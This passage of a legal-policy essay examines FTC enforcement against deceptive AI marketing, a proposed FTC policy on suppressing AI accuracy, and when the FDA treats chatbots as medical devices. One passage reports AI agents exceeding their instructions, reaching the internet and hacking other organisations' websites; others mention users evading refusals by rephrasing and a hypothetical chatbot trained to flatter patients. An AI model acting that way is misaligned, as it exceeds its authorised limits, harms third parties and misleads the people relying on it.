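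All five commissioners, including Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the agency, approved the final order in January 2025. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) called the complaint a great example of enforcing Section 5 against companies that deceive people about generative AI. But he also wrote that Congress "has not given us power to regulate AI standing alone." He declined to endorse the California bar's position and doubted that the public would gain from aggressively enforcing the lawyers' monopoly against a company that honestly advertised something less than a lawyer.

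On that view, DoNotPay could have sold the same half-page letters if it had described them modestly. The first count would not cover a general assistant that drafts a letter to a landlord if the company behind it has never compared it with a lawyer. The FTC could act against DoNotPay because the company had claimed to match a specific profession.

### Scanners, online stores and smart speakers

In November 2024, the FTC settled with Evolv over allegations that the company made false claims about its AI-powered screening system. Mistakes by such scanners can be fatal. The FTC (2025) lists the case as similar to those in Operation AI Comply but not part of it. The settlement was unusual because it let some school customers cancel their contracts, which helps a school dissatisfied with its scanner more than a promise of more careful advertising would.

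In several other cases, sellers used AI mainly to make promises of easy money believable. According to DiResta, FBA Machine guaranteed customers a substantial income from online stores that used AI-powered software, and the FTC alleged that customers lost more than $15 million. The FTC also acted against Growth Cave, another seller of business opportunities, over promises that AI would help buyers earn income.

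Air AI's pitch centred on an actual AI product, a "conversational AI" that it said could replace human customer service representatives. It told business owners that they would earn back tens of thousands of dollars within 30 days, according to CFO Dive, and that some could make millions. The FTC estimated that customers lost about $19 million. Some of the FTC's allegations concerned how well the product performed, but most of the case was about earnings and refunds, and a company can exaggerate the profits from software even if the software works well.

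Cox Media Group and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, sold local businesses a service called "Active Listening," which they said picked up relevant conversations through people's smart devices and used them to target advertisements. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that the firms were reselling email lists at a large markup. The firms also said that consumers had opted in, meaning that they had clicked through the terms of service of various apps. The FTC rejected this as consent for such an invasive service and added that the service would have violated Section 5 even if it had worked as advertised.

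Cox had to pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each. The FTC (2026) announced the final orders on August 27. The orders run for 20 years and require the firms to keep records that tend to show they have not complied, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight*.

### Why the FTC withdrew its order against Rytr

Rytr sold a general writing assistant whose uses included writing customer reviews. The FTC's 2024 complaint focused on this review service rather than on false advertising, and alleged that Rytr had broken Section 5 in two ways. The first was giving users the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive, a legal theory that makes a supplier liable for handing someone else the tools of deception. The second was an unfair practice, offering a service that could produce large numbers of reviews with no regard for their accuracy.

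Rytr settled and accepted a ban on offering any service dedicated to generating reviews or testimonials, or advertised as doing so. The commissioners approved the order 3–2 in December 2024, with Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissenting.

Ferguson became chairman the next month. In its July 2025 plan, America's AI Action Plan, the White House also told the FTC to review every final order, consent decree and injunction and, where appropriate, seek to change or set aside those that held back AI innovation too much. The FTC set aside the Rytr order on December 22, 2025. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the agency's first action to carry out the plan. The FTC seems to have reopened a final order on its own initiative only once or twice before in two decades, according to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*.

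The legal reasoning in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* does not depend on the plan. It lists three situations in which courts or the FTC have accepted the means-and-instrumentalities theory:

- a supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers
- the product is inherently deceptive
- the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break Section 5

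The FTC concluded that Rytr fit none of these situations. Rytr had not written deceptive marketing material for anyone, and its tool had an honest use, since a real customer could ask it for a first draft and then edit it. The complaint came closest to the third situation, because Rytr's records showed that some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews. But the complaint did not allege that anyone had published these reviews, or that Rytr knew of any unlawful use.

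By this account, the unfairness charge also failed. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The FTC found that the complaint had not adequately alleged any injury. The complaint had also claimed that the service had little or no legitimate use, while describing a legitimate use elsewhere.

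Much of this is persuasive. A complaint about fake reviews that does not identify a single published fake review has a serious gap. If possible misuse were enough to justify a complaint, the FTC could also act against a general chatbot that will write a review when asked. Ferguson made this point in his dissent by listing other things people might use to produce a false advertisement, including pencils, printers and billboards.

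The comparison with a pencil is less convincing, though, because a pencil does not make anything up. According to the original complaint, as quoted by Mondaq, Rytr's tool added "specific, often material details" that had no relation to what the user had typed. An honest customer would have to delete these invented details, but they are useful to someone who wants a hundred fake reviews. It is also hard to imagine an honest reason for one person to generate thousands of reviews, so the FTC might have asked how Rytr had interpreted its own records before concluding that nobody should have known.

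The old order was also fairly narrow. Rytr could still sell its writing assistant, but not a service dedicated to reviews or promoted for that purpose. That restriction seems unlikely to have threatened to strangle AI "in its cradle," as Ferguson's dissent put it. Unfairness law covers likely injury as well as past injury, so the agency could have tried to build a better case on the same facts. On balance, the FTC had good grounds for finding the complaint inadequate, but those grounds don't establish that such a tool can never be unfair.

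Five months after it withdrew the Rytr order, the FTC again used the means-and-instrumentalities theory, this time against MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, because they had supplied Cox with misleading sales pitches and answers to customers' questions. An AI lab could face the same charge if it gave a health-app company an inflated accuracy figure to pass on to patients. The lab would be much safer under the reasoning in Rytr if it only supplied a model and the company misdescribed it without the lab's knowledge.

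### What the cases have in common

In the successful cases, the FTC could compare a fairly definite promise with what the company had sold or tested. Several of these comparisons were easy. The FTC did not need a benchmark to establish that an email list was not a listening device, or that a chatbot company employed no lawyers. The Workado case required more technical work, but the unfavorable figures were already public.

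The current leadership seems comfortable with such cases, and the Rytr order cites DoNotPay as the kind of action the FTC will continue to bring. Observers disagree about how much enforcement remains. Mondaq's article argued that cases over what AI products can do had largely stopped, while DiResta, writing after the Cox case, saw only a narrowing. Each view has some support. The FTC is still bringing cases, but Air AI was mostly about earnings claims, and Cox was selling a capability that did not exist. We can't infer much from either case about how the FTC would treat a lab that has a capable model and respectable test results but slightly exaggerates those results in an advertisement.

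None of the orders restricts what a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable models, can claim about its models' abilities. This may be partly because labs have better evidence than DoNotPay had, their broadest claims are vague, and they can afford to fight a case in court. But the FTC has not explained its choice of targets, so its silence about a lab's advertising does not imply approval.

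### What can the FTC make a company pay?

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for its first deceptive advertisement. It can seek civil penalties when a company violates a final order against it, knowingly breaks certain trade rules, or knowingly does something that the FTC has already condemned in a litigated case against someone else. In the Cox case, the FTC put the penalty at up to $53,088 for each violation of a final order. A company under a consent order could therefore end up paying much more than it paid to settle. Workado paid nothing, but it could face large penalties if it repeated the 98% claim.

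A Supreme Court decision has made it harder for the FTC to get refunds for customers. For decades, the agency relied on a part of the FTC Act that provides for injunctions when it asked federal courts to make companies repay customers. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Court ruled unanimously that this part of the Act lets judges stop a practice but not order repayment.

The FTC can still get refunds without the company's agreement in two ways. If the company broke one of the FTC's trade rules, the agency can go straight to court. Otherwise it must first win a case in its own administrative system, and then persuade a judge that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. This second route is slow, and it may be getting riskier. PPC Land reports that in March 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out an in-house FTC order against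 the tax software company Intuit and questioned the agency's power to judge deceptive advertising cases itself. Consent orders are probably less open to this kind of challenge, since the companies agreed to them.

These rules help explain why the largest judgments are against people selling business opportunities. The FTC has specific rules for business opportunities and telemarketing, so it can ask a court for money when a seller breaks them. It has no comparable rule about chatbot accuracy. If a lab overstated how reliably its model recognises a heart attack, the FTC could seek an order against the claim, but the lab would owe refunds only if it agreed to them or the agency completed the slower route.

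Even a large judgment may produce little money. Courts often suspend most of the sum when the defendant cannot pay, usually on condition that the defendant has been honest about its finances. Air AI's operators have to pay $50,000 of their $18 million judgment, which is about 26 cents for every $100 of the roughly $19 million their customers lost. A large lab could not so easily claim to be unable to pay, so the limits in the FTC Act matter more in its case than its finances do.

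### Inquiries into the labs

The FTC has investigated the labs themselves. Its demand for documents from OpenAI became public in July 2023 and covered false statements ChatGPT had made about real people and how the company protected personal data. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, for harm to children. It issued the orders under its power to study an industry, which it can use without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. Neither inquiry appears to have led to public charges or a published report.

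On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The companies had disclosed cases in which their AI agents exceeded their instructions, got onto the internet and hacked other organisations' websites.

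Two weeks later the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are legally binding requests for evidence. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) relays an anonymous source's description of them. Each is more than 50 pages long. The FTC asks about security incidents and safeguards, and it wants marketing materials and details of privacy policies. It also plans to make senior executives testify about the companies' products.

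The request for marketing materials fits Ferguson's view that the FTC should police honesty and leave the regulation of AI itself to Congress. The agency could compare a lab's internal incident reports with its public statements about safety to check whether the lab had a reasonable basis for what it told customers. That could lead to the first FTC order against a frontier lab over its claims about a model. Given what prompted the investigation, such an order would more likely concern how well the lab controls its models than how well they answer medical questions.

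## Can a lab be held to its general promise of accurate answers?

The FTC has so far brought cases over fairly specific claims, such as a 98% accuracy rate or a "robot lawyer." Labs advertise general-purpose models in much broader terms, and in July 2026 the agency proposed a way to hold them to those terms. Under the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a lab could violate Section 5 by marketing a model as one that tries to give the best answer while secretly designing it to pursue some other aim.

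The FTC took comments on its proposed policy statement until July 31. On August 31, the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed it as a proposal. Even a final version would create no new duties, because a policy statement only explains how an agency interprets existing law. The FTC would still have to prove deception in each case.

### From slogans to deception

The FTC starts from the way labs sell their products. It argues that they market AI systems as problem-solving tools, and so lead customers to believe that the systems "aim to produce the best output possible given technological and resource constraints." Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, a submission from a technology policy think tank, reproduce much of the marketing that the FTC cites:

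- OpenAI wrote that it was "working hard to make AI systems more useful and reliable."
- Anthropic wrote that talking to its model Claude should be like talking to "a brilliant friend" who offers information "grounded in evidence."
- Anthropic also described Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure."
- xAI called its chatbot Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers."

*Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) reports that the FTC also quotes the taglines "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket." Sayyed directed the agency's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021.

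The FTC then argues that customers believe this marketing. People consult AI systems about health, money, schoolwork and relationships, and the agency cites a figure that they accept the output unchecked more than 90% of the time. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the agency concludes that customers expect accuracy unless the company tells them otherwise. But in a passage quoted in IAPP's *A view from DC*, the FTC accepts that users may also want short, clear answers, or may ask for something untrue because it is entertaining.

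On this theory, a lab deceives its customers if, without telling them, it steers the model toward an aim they neither asked for nor expect. The FTC's example is a lab that trains a model to change its answers to factual questions to correct what the lab sees as "historical injustices." The lab's motive makes no difference, whether it is profit, politics or compliance with a state law.

This goes well beyond the Workado case, in which the FTC had a published number to check. Here the FTC would infer the claim from general marketing and look at how the lab trained its model to show that the claim was false.

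### Honest mistakes and hidden aims

The FTC does not count ordinary hallucinations as deception. If a model invents a court case because of its technical limits, the lab has not broken a promise to try its best. But Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) points out that a lab could still deceive people about how often such errors happen. For example, if a lab's own tests found errors in 5% of answers about medication and it advertised a rate of 1%, the advertised rate would be deceptive.

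Technical limits are hard to separate from design choices, because labs partly control how readily a model guesses. In the article on hallucinations that the FTC quotes, OpenAI argues that standard training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Suppose a lab could prevent many false answers by letting its model answer "I don't know" more often, but chooses not to because users prefer confident answers. The model's false answers would then result partly from technical limits and partly from an aim that the lab has not disclosed.

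A lab may pursue an aim that users don't expect if it discloses that aim, but the further the design departs from their expectations, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that a sentence in the terms of service would not be enough, and that a single notice would probably fail if the company later moved it into the fine print. The familiar warning that a chatbot can make mistakes would not be enough either, because it covers errors, not the lab's aims. The FTC gives little guidance on what wording would be adequate.

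### The executive order and Colorado's law

The proposal responds to Executive Order 14365, which the White House issued in December 2025. The order gave the FTC 90 days to issue a policy statement explaining when the FTC Act preempts, or overrides, state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models." It also authorised the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The FTC published its proposal more than six months after the order.

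The FTC gives Colorado's AI Act as an example. It argues that a law against algorithmic discrimination could push a company to suppress a correct result because the result would disadvantage a protected group. A company that did this secretly would deceive its customers. Federal law forbids deception, so in the FTC's view it overrides any state law that requires deception.

Colorado had already replaced the law by then. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that xAI sued over the original version in April 2026, that the Justice Department joined the case, and that a federal court blocked enforcement. In May the legislature passed a substitute focused on disclosure and consumer rights, which takes effect in January 2027. The FTC said in a footnote that the new version "poses many of the same concerns."

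A state law can conflict with a federal one if nobody can obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. ICLE, a research centre for law and economics, gives an example of the first kind. State law required makers of generic drugs to change their warning labels, but federal law stopped them from doing so on their own.

AI companies are not in that position. Sayyed points out that a company could follow Colorado's law and tell its customers so, which by the FTC's own reasoning would prevent the deception. This seems to refute the broad preemption claim. A narrower claim, that obeying a state law does not excuse a false advertisement, would be easier to defend, and Sayyed recommends that the FTC make only that one. In any case, courts decide whether a federal law preempts a state law, and they would give an agency's policy statement limited weight.

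### Does Section 5 reach this far?

Sayyed supports parts of the proposal, including its treatment of fine print, but argues that the FTC has assumed things it needs to prove. He considers much of the quoted marketing to be puffery. When an implied claim is not reasonably clear from an advertisement, the FTC needs outside evidence, such as surveys, that consumers take the advertisement to make that claim. He argues that the FTC should gather this evidence separately for each company.

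The 90% figure is weak evidence of what people believe. Szóka and colleagues trace it to a Forbes article about an Anthropic report, which found that 8.7% of users checked important facts and claims in their conversations with Claude. The others may have been busy or may not have cared much about the answer, so the figure does not show what they thought Anthropic had trained Claude to do. There is also evidence of distrust, including a YouGov survey cited in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026).

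ICLE adds that labs openly warn about errors. OpenAI has written that accuracy "will never reach 100%," and Google tells people not to rely on Gemini for medical advice. ICLE thinks a reasonable consumer would not expect perfect accuracy or neutrality after such specific warnings. But many of these warnings appear in terms of service. People can also expect some mistakes without expecting the company to cause them deliberately.

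The FTC has a reasonable reply to some of this. The word "accurate" on a product page is closer to a factual claim than "brilliant friend" is, at least for questions with known answers. The rule against deceptive omissions also helps the agency. People who buy a kitchen scale assume the manufacturer has not secretly set it to read low, even if no advertisement says so. The FTC can sometimes presume such beliefs without a survey.

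The comparison works well for a chatbot that gives a deliberately false date, but less well for one that gives marriage advice, where people may want quite different things from the answer. The FTC could learn more by surveying users about what they think labs design chatbots to do. Sayyed also suggests that the agency use its power to demand information from companies before it finishes the statement.

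### Accurate compared with what?

To say that a lab has distorted a model's answers, the FTC needs some idea of what the undistorted answers would have been. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF explained in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that no untouched version of a chatbot exists to supply them. A lab first trains a model to reproduce statistical patterns in a huge collection of text. At this stage the model is bad at many useful tasks and may not stop writing when it should. The lab then trains it further, partly by having people choose which of several answers they prefer. Those choices inevitably reflect somebody's judgment about what a good answer is.

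The three groups conclude that "accuracy" has no clear meaning for a language model as a whole, but accept that individual facts in its answers can be right or wrong. The FTC may therefore still be able to act on some factual errors. If engineers train a model to give the wrong year for a drug's approval, nobody needs a neutral model to recognise the problem. Sayyed would limit the policy to verifiable matters, such as whether a system consulted the sources it named or followed a promised restriction.

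The FTC's own line is much less precise. It concedes that the line around bias may be "difficult to draw," but insists that a lab crosses it by forcing a system to put one ideological objective "over all else." Few commercial chatbots are likely to fit that description. The hard cases are models that balance accuracy against several other aims, which the FTC accepts is often what users expect.

Civil rights groups also reject the assumption that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. The ACLU's *AI Policy Statement; Matter No. P264200* (2026) describes a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women because men searched for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. Correcting for this difference in search behavior would make the recommendations more accurate as well as fairer.

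Some corrections, however, can reduce accuracy. If a lender's model already predicts defaults as well as the data allow, adjusting its scores to equalise approval rates between groups could make the predictions worse. The FTC would therefore have to find out why the groups' results differed, and how the correction changed the error rate, before accusing a company of suppressing accuracy.

### Advertisements and answers

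Many critics of the proposal approve of the FTC's cases against Workado and DoNotPay. They distinguish what a company tells customers about its product from the product's output, because the First Amendment protects the two kinds of speech differently.

Advertising is commercial speech, and the Supreme Court set out the test for restricting it in *Central Hudson* (1980). A court first asks whether the speech concerns a lawful activity and is not misleading. If it fails either condition, the Constitution does not protect it and the government may ban it. If it passes, the government must show that the restriction directly advances a substantial government interest and is no broader than necessary. An advertisement that misleads people about a chatbot's error rate fails the first step, so the FTC need not meet the other requirements.

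A chatbot's answer about history or politics usually isn't an advertisement. Critics compare it with the social media feeds in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to display as its own expression. The Court wrote that it is not the government's job to "un-bias" private speech. Critics argue that labs make similar choices when they train models, and that users have a right to receive the results. Outside commerce, the Constitution usually protects even false statements, unless they fall into a category such as fraud or defamation.

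Their case is strong but not settled. The Supreme Court did not decide the status of AI outputs in *Moody*, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised the use of AI as an open question in a separate opinion. The ACLU also limits the argument by treating the use of a model to screen tenants or job applicants as conduct, which governments can regulate.

The FTC could reply that it would be enforcing a lab's promises, not correcting its model's opinions. Szóka and colleagues answer that the agency "cannot police claims of accuracy or objectivity without policing accuracy and objectivity." They cite a 2004 petition asking the FTC to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive. Timothy Muris, then the chairman, declined because the agency would have had to evaluate the content of the news.

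That answer is more convincing for objectivity than for accuracy. The FTC did not need a view on politics to challenge Workado's figure, and in some cases it could also rely on a lab's internal training instructions. But nobody can measure "fair and balanced" as they could Workado's figure. The FTC's examples of steering also invite suspicion about its purpose, because they all concern aims such as equity or "left-wing ideology," while a footnote exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity. Sayyed notes that an undisclosed safety refusal also steers users away from what they wanted. He recommends one rule for all hidden aims, whatever their politics.

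The disclosure requirement raises a separate problem. The government can generally require advertisers to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. A statement that a lab had put ideology ahead of accuracy would go beyond that, since the lab may sincerely believe that its choices produce better answers. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suggest publishing facts instead, such as a model's training sources or its system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot. Requiring either would be easier to defend in court, though a system prompt would not show what the lab had taught the model during training.

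### Could the theory reach medical answers?

The FTC mentions health only as one of the areas in which people trust AI, and its exception for hallucinations excludes the most common complaint about medical answers. If a lab designs a model to give good advice and it wrongly reassures someone with chest pain, the proposal does not treat the mistake as deception. The older rules on net impression and substantiation would instead apply to a lab that implies its chatbot is reliable on such questions.

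The new theory would apply more naturally to a chatbot with a hidden commercial aim. For example, a chatbot might recommend a medicine because the manufacturer had paid the lab. Szóka and colleagues, who oppose the proposal, accept that such undisclosed advertising may be deceptive. Or a lab might discover that people return more often to a chatbot that agrees with them, and train it to agree without telling them. A patient who hopes that a lump is harmless could then be told that it is. The FTC would have a stronger case in these medical examples than in its political ones, because medical facts are often easier to check and the agency already presumes that health claims matter to consumers.

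An older case about a health book suggests how a court might treat broader promises. In 1967 the FTC ruled against Rodale Press, whose advertising promised that readers of *The Health Finder* would find "the answer to any health problem." The agency said it was challenging the advertising, not the book. A federal appeals court set the order aside the next year because the FTC had changed its theory during the case, so the decision is a weak precedent. Szóka and colleagues still think the FTC might have a viable case against an AI service that made similar claims.

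In *FTC v. Agora Financial* (2020), a federal district court considered a book offering a method for treating type 2 diabetes. The court refused to make the publisher prove the book's medical claims, but it found two misrepresentations in the advertising. The publisher had said that the method had nothing to do with changing one's diet, although part of it did, and that science had proven it could reverse diabetes in 28 days. The court added that it would have had to examine the claims of effectiveness if the publisher had sold a medical product or service.

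A lab would want a court to treat its chatbot like the book, but a chatbot looks more like a service. It responds to one person's symptoms, asks questions and suggests what to do next, while a book gives every reader the same text. Treating the chatbot as a service would not remove all constitutional protection. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court treated talk therapy by licensed counsellors as speech and required rigorous review of a Colorado law that restricted it. Even so, a lab that advertised reliable medical advice would be in a weaker position than a publisher. The FTC could make its case from the advertisement and the lab's evidence for it, without judging each answer.

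### Commissioners the president can dismiss

The FTC's only two commissioners, both Republicans, approved the proposal. Federal law had long allowed a president to dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss them at will. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects commissioners to follow the president's priorities more closely and to apply the law less consistently over time.

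In 2020, Republican lawmakers wanted the FTC to act against alleged censorship by social media platforms. Its Republican chairman, Joe Simons, replied that the agency's authority "focuses on commercial speech, not political content curation." Politico reported that month that White House aides were interviewing possible replacements for him. A chairman who gives the same answer today has less protection against being replaced, which may change how the FTC responds to such requests.

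A future FTC could also use the same theory to accuse a lab of suppressing accuracy in its model's answers about climate science or vaccine safety, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF warn. This makes the proposal's exceptions less dependable for labs. A lab might train its model to follow current medical guidelines, and new commissioners might then regard those guidelines as the ideological distortion.

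Courts would limit such swings in the cases they hear, because they now interpret the FTC Act without deferring to the agency's view. But most of the AI companies that the FTC has accused have settled, and in those cases the commissioners' reading of the law matters much more. That reading could change during a 20-year consent order, which spans five presidential terms.

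## When do a seller's words make software a medical device?

The FTC can examine the advertising of any chatbot. The FDA must first establish that the chatbot is a medical device, which depends on what the seller intends people to use it for.

The device definition in Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, to diagnose "other conditions", or to affect the structure or any function of the body. A product doesn't have to work to meet the definition, so a useless gadget is a device if its seller offers it as a cure.

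Whether the FDA has jurisdiction over a material can depend on the seller's intent. When the agency issued its current rule on intended use, it noted in the Federal Register (2021) that industrial silicone is outside its jurisdiction. But the government prosecuted a clinic operator who injected liquid silicone into people's bodies, and the evidence of intent included the operator's promises that it would enlarge their buttocks.

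### Evidence of what a seller intends

The FDA's regulation on the subject, 21 CFR 801.4, concerns the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for a product's labelling, so a company cannot decide the question just by declaring what it intended. In a case against a Minnesota shop that sold synthetic marijuana as incense, the judge told jurors to consider what a reasonable person would conclude the seller intended, given all the relevant information.

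Under the regulation, which appears in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), the evidence can include:

- the seller's expressions, such as labels, advertisements, and oral or written statements
- the product's design or composition
- the circumstances of distribution, such as the seller's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose it does not advertise

A seller's expressions include more than its advertisements. The FDA gives the example of a device called "CardioCalm," whose name alone implies a use on the heart. The government has also relied on marketing memos, statements in training sessions and instructions to sales staff. A lab's chatbot could therefore count as a medical device if its sales team pitches it to clinics as a way to sort patients by urgency, even if the launch video never mentions medicine.

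The FDA gives an example of how design can be evidence of intended use: a stent whose maker states one use but sizes it for another. Some commenters on the rule objected that using such evidence would discourage companies from making products with several uses. The FDA disagreed and pointed to its treatment of software. When it reviews a program, it may disregard a function that the maker has built in but locked, and the maker must obtain any necessary authorisation before unlocking it.

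That solution doesn't fit a general-purpose model very well. The same network that discusses a rash also writes poems and computer code, so engineers can't switch off its medical ability separately. A lab can train the model to refuse medical questions, but users can sometimes get around a refusal by rephrasing.

The circumstances of a sale can show what a product is for even when the seller doesn't say. In one case, people sold balloons of laughing gas in the car park at a rock concert. They didn't need to advertise, because everyone there knew what the balloons were for, and the court remarked that the lack of labelling might strengthen the case against them. In another case, a manufacturer denied that its latex gloves were intended for medical procedures. Its only customer was the US government, which bought the gloves solely for medical use, and the court found that they were devices.

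These precedents help the FDA less with a general chatbot. The incense claim was a sham, and the gloves had one buyer with one purpose. A lab that describes its chatbot as a tool for writing emails and planning trips is telling the truth, even if many of its customers also ask about chest pain. A product can have more than one intended use, but the FDA would have to show that the lab intends the medical one too.

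A seller can also give a new intended use to a product that someone else made. Under 801.4, a distributor that intends a product for a different use than its supplier did must provide labelling for that use. A start-up that turns a lab's general model into a symptom checker therefore cannot rely on the lab's more modest description.

### Does it matter that the seller knows?

Labs know that people ask their chatbots for medical advice, and some publish figures on how often. In 2021 the FDA amended 21 CFR 801.4 to clarify when such knowledge counts as evidence of intended use, but the amendment is narrower than many summaries suggest.

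It arose from a dispute over doctors' off-label use of drugs and devices. Once the FDA has authorised a product for one purpose, a doctor may generally use it for another, which is called off-label use. The old regulation ended by requiring a manufacturer that knew of another use to provide adequate labelling for it. Companies complained that if they learned doctors were using a product off-label, they would have to add instructions for that use, but could not lawfully sell the product with those instructions until the FDA had approved them.

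The FDA proposed deleting the sentence in 2015. In 2017 it tried to replace the sentence with a test based on "the totality of the evidence," but industry groups objected and that version never took effect. The final rule, in force since September 2021, deleted the sentence and added that the FDA will not regard a firm as intending an unapproved new use "based solely on" the firm's knowledge that health care providers are prescribing or using its device that way. The FDA can still combine that knowledge with other evidence.

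The proviso covers only health care providers' use of devices that the FDA has authorised or exempted from premarket notification. In a footnote to the 2021 rule, the FDA stated that its position does not apply to products with no lawful medical use. A general chatbot that has never been through the FDA's process is such a product, and most people who ask it about their symptoms are not doctors.

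Lawyers disagree about what this means for labs. Mintz's *The AI Search Engine Doctor Is Always In* reads the amendment as protecting a company that merely knows people use its chatbot for medical advice. That reading seems to go further than the proviso's wording. Martin and Peile's Petrie-Flom Center essay would count such knowledge against the lab.

The footnote lets the FDA argue that a seller's knowledge of how people use its product is enough, but a court might not agree. In the cases the agency cites, the government usually had more than knowledge, such as a false label or a revealing place of sale. Knowledge alone would also be too broad a test, because it would make many ordinary products medical devices. Companies that sell frozen peas, for example, presumably know that people put them on sprained ankles. A lab's knowledge is therefore best seen as strengthening other evidence,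 particularly if the lab advertises how many people ask its chatbot about their health.

### When disclaimers fail

In the 2021 rule, the FDA argued that if only promotional claims counted, sellers could evade regulation by leaving out the medical claim or saying something untrue. Courts have accepted similar reasoning. One case involved a seller who had labelled imitation cocaine as incense "not for drug use." In another, which the FDA quoted when it proposed the rule, a court reasoned that a seller who hints at a cure "with a wink and a nudge" has still made a medical claim.

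Laboratory tests provide some of the clearest recent examples. Manufacturers can sell certain tests without the usual FDA review if they label them "for research use only." *Agena Bioscience, Inc* (2024), an FDA warning letter to a San Diego company, concerned a panel that tests for genetic variants in colorectal tumours. The company stated on both the label and its website that the panel was not for use in diagnostic procedures.

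The FDA found that Agena's disclaimers were inconsistent with how it did business. The company had shipped panels to clinical testing laboratories, and its regulatory director told an inspector that it sold to companies that analysed patient samples for diagnosis. Its website featured a hospital system that used its products to profile tumours. The site also quoted Agena's chief executive, who was proud that a newborn screening programme had chosen the company's system. Mintz (2024) called the disclaimers ineffective against this evidence.

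The FDA reached a similar conclusion in *DRG Instruments GmbH* (2025) about a German company's saliva test for the hormone cortisol. On its website, DRG recommended the research version of the test for "easy sampling in babies and kids" and listed diagnosis among its applications. DRG also instructed people not to eat or brush their teeth for half an hour before giving a sample, which makes more sense for testing patients than for developing a test. DRG produced letters in which customers certified that they knew the product was for research, but the FDA concluded from those customers' websites that they were doing clinical testing.

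The certification letters matter for chatbots because labs often put similar promises in their terms of use. When a user clicks to agree not to seek medical advice, the lab has a record of that promise, but the record would be of little use if the lab's advertisements showed people asking its chatbot for medical advice.

Warning letters are the FDA's allegations, not court decisions, and both companies sold products with an obvious clinical use. It is harder to show that a chatbot's disclaimer is insincere. If a lab says its assistant is not for diagnosis and its marketing is consistent with that, the FDA has to argue from the assistant's design and what the lab knows about its users. In July 2025 the agency sent a warning letter to a prominent wellness company. Mintz's *FDA Warning Letter Reminds Industry That Wellness Claims Only Go So Far* (2025) describes the letter as a reminder that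 a product's other features can establish its intended use.

A company that accepts that its product is a medical device can still claim too much for it. In *Technological Medical Advancements LLC* (2025), the FDA warned a seller of infrared therapy devices because its claims went beyond the exemption for heat lamps that relieve minor aches. The company had advertised "treatment of various pathologies," which shows that a claim can be medical without naming a disease.

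### What device status requires

The FDA places devices in three classes according to risk. Makers in all three classes have to report injuries, generally have to register their business and list the device, and in most cases have to run a quality system. Moderate-risk products usually reach the market through the 510(k) route, which relies on comparison with a device already on sale. According to the Congressional Research Service, a maker with a novel product of low or moderate risk can use a separate route called De Novo. The maker of a diagnostic chatbot might well need De Novo or full premarket approval, since there appears to be no authorised generative AI device that it could use for comparison.

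The continuing duties can be just as demanding. In the DRG inspection, the FDA criticised an inadequate investigation into why 17 of 80 bottles of a control solution failed a test, and complaint records that lacked a customer's telephone number. Agena had told its customers that some batches could miss certain mutations, but had not sent the FDA a written report of the correction. A lab whose chatbot was a device could also have to report a fix to the FDA if it discovered that the model was missing signs of sepsis and released an update to correct it.

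Frequent updates are a problem in themselves, because the FDA generally evaluates a device at one point in time and may require a new submission when it changes. Congress eased this in 2022 by allowing makers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes what the maker will modify and how it will assess the result. The maker can then make those changes without a new submission. This suits a company that retrains its model on more X-rays every few months much better than a lab that replaces its entire model and cannot predict what the next one will be able to do.

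A company that sells an unauthorised device risks seizure of its goods, an injunction and civil penalties. The FDA can also stop imports, as it did with DRG's tests. These sanctions are serious for an AI lab, since even one device function could bring part of its main product under the FDA's rules.

### How the law treats general-purpose goods

Regulators faced this problem long before chatbots, with products such as centrifuges, which can spin blood or paint. Since 1977, a rule now in eCFR's *Exemptions for device establishments* has exempted makers of "general purpose articles such as chemical reagents or laboratory equipment" from registering with the FDA. The exemption applies only if people trained in using the articles generally know what they are for and the maker does not label or promote them for medical uses.

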